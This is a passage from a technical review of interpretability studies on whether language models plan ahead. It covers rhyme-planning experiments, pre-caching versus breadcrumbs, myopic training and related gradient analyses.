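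Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen3 and mostly did not find it. Their analysis of the 14-billion-parameter model suggests that the rhyme has little influence on how it starts the second line. A few tokens before the line ends, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings in the sound to match. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features, fewer than 20 per cent of the lines rhymed, even though the models had originally rhymed all of these couplets.

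They then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet. Qwen3-14B followed the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming, so the first condition was met. To test the second, they removed the last word from the steered line and from the original, and compared how easily the model could finish each with the new rhyme while the steering continued. There was almost no difference. Steering had changed the earlier words in the line, but the changed words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

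The model sometimes seemed to prepare the last few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active shortly before that word, and the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in unrelated children's stories. Even in the largest model they analysed, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the context to it.

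Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a test that looks similar. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still tended to write a word that rhymes with "brick". For all their models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the replacement word belonged to that family about as often.

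In one of their examples, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The first two words are the same, and the rest leads up to "light".

Part of this result could come from the subject of the poem. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, as are the second lines, so "light" is a likely last word even without a rhyme. Steering towards a new rhyme family while keeping the same first line reduces this problem, but the average of many "-ight" lines may also encode their subject. A stricter test would use pairs of rhyme families whose words have similar meanings.

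### Model, method or definition?

The disagreement about the line break comes from differences between the models. Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues, found the effect in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3 or Llama-3, and steering gave the same result as patching. Model size can't fully explain this, because Gemma-2-9B shows the effect and Llama-3.1-70B does not.

Tokenization doesn't explain the difference well either. Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge a comma and the following line break into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma-3 models showed no effect even though they split text the same way as the largest, and the first lines in Maar and colleagues' examples end without a comma. Nobody has identified what in the architecture or training causes the difference.

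Maar and colleagues find that Qwen3's second line leads up to its rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of this. Their different methods probably explain most of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place while the model chose the last word. Strong steering towards a rhyme can force that rhyme into almost any line, which would hide a modest difference between two lines. Maar and colleagues removed everything but the second line, so their test can detect slight preparation, perhaps only in the last two or three words. They also required only a result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering may have left part of the old rhyme in place. Running both tests on the same lines from Qwen3-14B would show how much of the disagreement remains.

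The claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters depends on how planning is defined. Maar and colleagues call it forward planning when steering at the last word changes a later rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also accept changes made at the end of the first line as evidence for their first condition. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as conditioning on a word already in the prompt, which seems more accurate. Few people would call the word "night" a plan, even though replacing "wing" with it in the text would also change the rhyme.

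The studies also differ in what the supposed plan contains. It was a particular word, "rabbit", in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but mostly a sound shared by many words in the open models. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", steering changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than the same method had on whole rhyme families. A probe trained on exact tokens would treat "night" and "light" as different answers, so it could fail on a state that fully determines the rhyme, or succeed by predicting the most common word with the right sound.

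## Why hidden states anticipate later tokens, and whether that is planning

At the token "in", a language model's immediate task is to predict "New", so it isn't obvious why its hidden state should contain anything about "York". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations and a training experiment to distinguish them.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

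Pre-caching means that the model computes something at one position because later positions need it, although the immediate next token does not. The best argument for it is that ordinary training rewards it directly. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss for the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient that updates them is a sum over pairs of positions:

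$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the position itself. The terms with $j > i$ act through attention to change the earlier hidden state so that it helps a later prediction. In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the loss on "City" therefore helps to train the computation at "in". Preparing ahead is also useful because the model does about as much computation for an obvious token as for a difficult one. An easy position can therefore have spare capacity to help with a later token that needs more computation than one position can supply.

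Breadcrumbs are information that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happens to help predict later ones. This explanation is plausible because neighbouring words often depend on the same facts. To predict "New", the model has to infer that the sentence is about a place in New York, and the same fact helps predict "York" and "City" without any separate preparation.

The two explanations differ only in why training produced the earlier hidden state. A probe for $k = 2$ could succeed under either one, and activation patching doesn't distinguish them because later positions use that state in both cases.

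### Myopic training

Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j > i$ and called the result myopic training. A later position can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training treats those states as fixed inputs. The loss on "City" can change how the model uses the state at "in" when processing "York", but it can't change the state at "in" to make that state more useful.

Attention multiplies each earlier state by two matrices to produce a key, which determines how strongly to attend to that state, and a value, which is the information to copy. Wu and colleagues count these matrices as part of the later position's computation, so the later loss still trains them. A myopic model can therefore learn to retrieve information from earlier states, but its training does not encourage it to store information there for later use.

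The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. Wu and colleagues estimated it by training one myopic model and one ordinary model. They also proved that gradient descent without the later terms reaches a myopic solution, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the theorem is only a loose justification for the experiments.

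### A task that requires preparation

To check that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \end{cases}$$

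The value $\sin(10x_n)$ helps only with later outputs, and only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions. A two-layer model can solve the task by computing this sine at every position in its first layer, then adding up the previous ten sines in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them at once.

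The losses below are divided by $p$, so that they are comparable between columns. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models learned little, and they learned nothing at $p = 1$. Perhaps most surprisingly, the ordinary model learned to compute the sines even at $p = 0.01$, where most of them go unused because all of the next ten switches are off about 90 per cent of the time.

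Linear probes confirmed how it did so. From the state at position $n$, they could read $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer, but the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. The probes can't have computed the sine themselves, because for normally distributed $x$ the correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$. We can rarely rule this out with such certainty for probes on language models.

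Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. With the longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers rose to 99 per cent, while the myopic model's fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Predicting another zero takes almost no work, so the ordinary model can use those positions to work on the answer, but myopic training does not encourage this. The longer input also makes it harder for attention to find the right digits, which probably explains why the myopic model got worse instead of staying the same.

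### The gap on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million web passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A third model, which could not attend to earlier positions, reached only 5.33. Access to the earlier text thus lowered cross-entropy by 2.05 in the ordinary model. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent, without any training signal to prepare for later tokens, so breadcrumbs seem to be nearly sufficient for a model of this size.

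The gap varied with position. On a long sample from books, the myopic model was better at the start of the sequence, where it can use all its computation to predict the next token and has little earlier text to draw on. It soon fell behind as the text grew longer. Passages of 64 tokens may therefore understate how much preparation matters in a long document.

Wu and colleagues then compared Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

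The Pythia experiment is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed far more data, so all of them started from published checkpoints that had been trained in the ordinary way. They were then trained on another 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, either ordinarily or myopically. The myopic runs may have kept some of the preparation already in the weights, which would make the gap between the two kinds of training too small. Alternatively, larger models may have had more to relearn than the extra training allowed, which would make the gap too large and make it grow with model size. Training models of several sizes myopically from scratch would settle this.

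### What does a small gap prove?

The myopia gap is a property of an architecture and a kind of text. A small gap means that a model can do almost as well without pre-caching, but a particular trained model may still pre-cache. Wu and colleagues make this point by dividing the gap into the harm preparation does to current predictions and the benefit it brings to later ones. Suppose preparation makes GPT-2's predictions 0.50 worse at the positions where it happens and 0.62 better at later ones. The gap would be 0.12. It would also be 0.12 if preparation did no harm and improved later predictions by 0.12, although the first model uses far more of its capacity for later tokens.

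Another GPT-2 was trained to estimate how much any preparation for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. It took all its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model, which had already done any such preparation, so it had to predict only the immediate next token. Its cross-entropy was 3.26, just 0.02 better than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens seems to worsen next-token prediction very little.

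This result doesn't rule out preparation that has little effect on next-token prediction. In the sine task at $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's entire loss was 0.0030, so the same test could have lowered it by at most that much, even though the model computes a sine at every position purely for later use. When the immediate task is easy, a model can pre-cache extensively without predicting the next token any worse.

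An average gap can also be small when a few tokens have large gaps. A gap of 0.12 would result if one token in 20 became 2.4 worse and the other 19 did not change. Rhyme words, closing brackets and the answers to sums are a small share of ordinary text, so GPT-2's average gap is weak evidence about how much the model prepares for them.

### Shared weights as a third source

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't help predict its own next token, even if no later position reads it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) attributes this to the transformer applying the same weights at every position. For example, to predict the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are", the model needs to know whether the subject is plural. Training adjusts the weights to compute this at "cabinet", and the same weights may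 also compute it at "to", where it hardly helps predict the next token.

Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into three parts for any chosen hidden state:

1. The direct part comes from the loss on the immediate next token and passes through that state.
2. The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens and also passes through that state, by way of attention.
3. The shared part does not pass through the state at all, but changes the weights that compute it.

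The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient, and myopic training removes only the pre-cached part. Whatever remains in a myopic model's states may therefore come from the shared part, a possibility that the contrast between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out.

Two toy tasks show what each part contributes. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to name the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it has to name the token that most often followed "A". While the model reads the random tokens, neither the running majority nor knowing that the previous token was "A" helps it predict the next one.

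Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to remove the pre-cached part. They removed sharing between the two phases by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest.

| Accuracy over 10 runs | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic with separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

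Majority needs no preparation, because one attention layer can count the tokens when the answer is due. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, because the first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A" before the second can find the marked tokens. The mark has no immediate use during the random phase, so training doesn't reward a myopic model for making it. Probes for the two features during that phase were least accurate in the models that lacked both the pre-cached and the shared part, and adding back either part made the probes more accurate.

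The mark in Conditioned Majority records that the previous token was "A". It is a clear case of pre-caching, but it contains no forecast of a coming token. Language models need similar marks to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, so part of any myopia gap may come from storing them.

### Squares on an Othello board

The board game Othello is a cleaner test than language because we can work out exactly which information is useless for the next move. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random legal games, written as lists of moves, and used linear probes to read the colour of each square from the model's hidden states. They call an occupied square useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves. At every layer, the probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones, though they could still read both.

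To find out where these features came from, they trained the model twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. They took the probes from the first run. At each step of the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a probe's reading towards its value in the finished model. A positive total means that part of the gradient helped build the feature. The table gives 95 per cent intervals.

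| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped with useful squares but made no detectable contribution to useless ones, which explains why the model represents those less well. The pre-cached part contributed to useless squares, but the shared part probably contributed more, since their intervals barely overlap. A researcher who found a useless square in the hidden state might conclude that the model was preparing for a later move, even though most of the training signal for that square seems to have come from other positions.

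All these figures come from a single pair of runs, so the intervals don't include variation between separately trained models. The figures cover 16 central squares at every fourth move, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

### Which language features serve later tokens?

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a much larger model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pre-caching simply grew with size.

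The two groups used different texts, architectures and amounts of training, but the difference in how they block the gradient may matter more. Wu and colleagues let the key and value matrices learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values, so these matrices learn only from a position attending to itself. If the experiments followed that description, the myopic models were also at a disadvantage in learning to attend to earlier positions, and part of the 0.76 does not come from preparation. Training the TinyStories models with both ways of blocking the gradient would show how much.

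Grammar did not seem to require pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones, where the direct part contributed much more to these features than the pre-cached part. The exception was a feature for how far through the story a token came. The pre-cached part contributed more to that feature in the second and third layers.

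Repeating a large model's training to trace its gradients would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma-2-2B. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, switched each one off at a token where it was highly active, and compared the model's predictions with and without it while keeping the text the same. If $D_k$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions at offset $k$, the score is

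$$Q = \frac{D_2 + D_3 + \dots}{D_1}$$

A low $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects the immediate next token, and a high $Q$ means that it mainly affects the tokens after it. Of the 14,565 features in the analysis, these were among the most extreme:

| Feature, from its automatic description | Q |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
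| Articles and determiners before nouns | 0.013 |
| Colons or punctuation marks | 757 |
| Software permissions and licences | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in programs | 13,711 |

Features for articles affect little beyond the following word. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were over-represented at both ends. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal languages require more pre-caching because a program's structure at one point constrains what can come much later.

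Because $Q$ is a ratio, its largest values need some caution. In code, syntax often leaves only one possible next token, so switching off a feature can hardly change the prediction. If $D_1$ is 0.00001 and the later divergences add up to 0.1, $Q$ is 10,000 even though the effect on later tokens is small. A very high value may therefore mainly reflect that the next token was certain. $Q$ also describes the finished model, and Rofin and colleagues note that it can't show what happened earlier in training.

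In the experiment most relevant to next-token probes, they tested whether features with a high $Q$ are the ones that make later tokens readable. They trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden states to predict tokens several positions ahead, using the model's own unembedding, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the main directions the maps used. This match correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so on average the maps relied more on features that affect the immediate next token than on features that mainly affect later ones.

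Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what a linear readout uses on ordinary text, where it relies more on features that often help than on those that matter only in code. It doesn't show that pre-cached features are useless for predicting later tokens in the texts where they are active.

### Separating prediction from preparation

A larger experiment tests whether predicting the next token and helping later positions compete for capacity in the same hidden state. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They inserted a placeholder after each token, and the model predicted the next token at the placeholder's position. Later positions could read the states of all the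 real tokens, but only those of the 64 most recent placeholders. The states at the real tokens could therefore specialise in helping later positions.

This lowered the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. The extra positions also give the model more computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control with the same number of positions. In the control, the placeholders both made the predictions and stored the long-term information. The control lowered the loss by 0.021 in the smallest model and 0.048 in the largest.

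The separated design outperformed the control by 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes, which suggests that the benefit of separating the jobs did not grow with scale. Monea and colleagues expect the design's total advantage to keep growing, but the growth so far came from the part of the gain that the control shared. Most of these figures come from one run each, although three runs at 131 million parameters confirmed that the separated design was better than the control.

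Wu and colleagues separated the two jobs another way, by having a second GPT-2 supply the earlier states, and found a benefit close to 0.02. The models and texts were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Both results suggest that preparing for later positions only slightly worsens the prediction of the next token. Neither shows what the preparation consists of; it could just as easily be a record of the text so far as a guess about what comes next.

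### Three meanings of "predicting ahead"

The statement that a language model predicts ahead can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

| Claim | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Later tokens are readable from the hidden state | probes at k ≥ 2, compared with baselines |
| Later losses shaped the hidden state | myopic training and the three-part split of the gradient |
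| The model acts on a represented future word | patching, steering and switching features on or off |

The first claim can be true without the second, because a probe could read "York" even in a myopic model, where the facts that predict "New" also predict "York". Wu and colleagues did not probe their myopic GPT-2 for later tokens, but doing so would directly test how much of a probe's accuracy at $k = 2$ depends on pre-caching. If the same probe did equally well on the myopic and ordinary models, breadcrumbs and shared weights would be enough to explain its accuracy.

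Later losses can train a model to compute something that does not help predict later tokens. In the sine task, they trained the model to compute $\sin(10x_n)$, but this value does not help predict the next numbers, which are random. The mark for "the previous token was A" is similar.

The third claim is independent of the second. When Qwen3-14B represents "accountant" before it writes "an", the future word helps to predict the immediate next token. The direct part of the gradient reinforces this, so in principle a myopic model could learn it too. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if it shapes the text leading up to it, and when it shapes the very next token, it is useful immediately. Pre-caching, by definition, is computation that the next token does not need. The size of the myopia gap is therefore not evidence for or against planning in their sense.

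The first claim also doesn't imply the third, as Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments showed. Even in Gemma-3-27B, where patching the line break did change the rhyme, the test shows only how the finished model uses the information at the line break, not whether losses on later tokens put it there.

Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing is partly responsible. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, the training text supplies "an" anyway. The mistake raises the loss only at "an", and the model then predicts "accountant" from a correct context. When the model generates its own text, a wrong article can make the rest of the phrase wrong too. They therefore expect reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, to encourage more planning, but they did not test this.

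Training on later tokens can help with puzzles that require looking ahead. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a transformer feed its hidden states back into itself for several steps before it wrote a token, and trained those steps to predict the next several tokens. The model solved 35.5 per cent of full-size Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5 per cent after standard training. Adding the same number of blank tokens without this training brought no improvement on those puzzles, so the extra positions alone can't explain the gain. But feeding the states back also gives the model more sequential computation, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that computation from the effect of training on later tokens.
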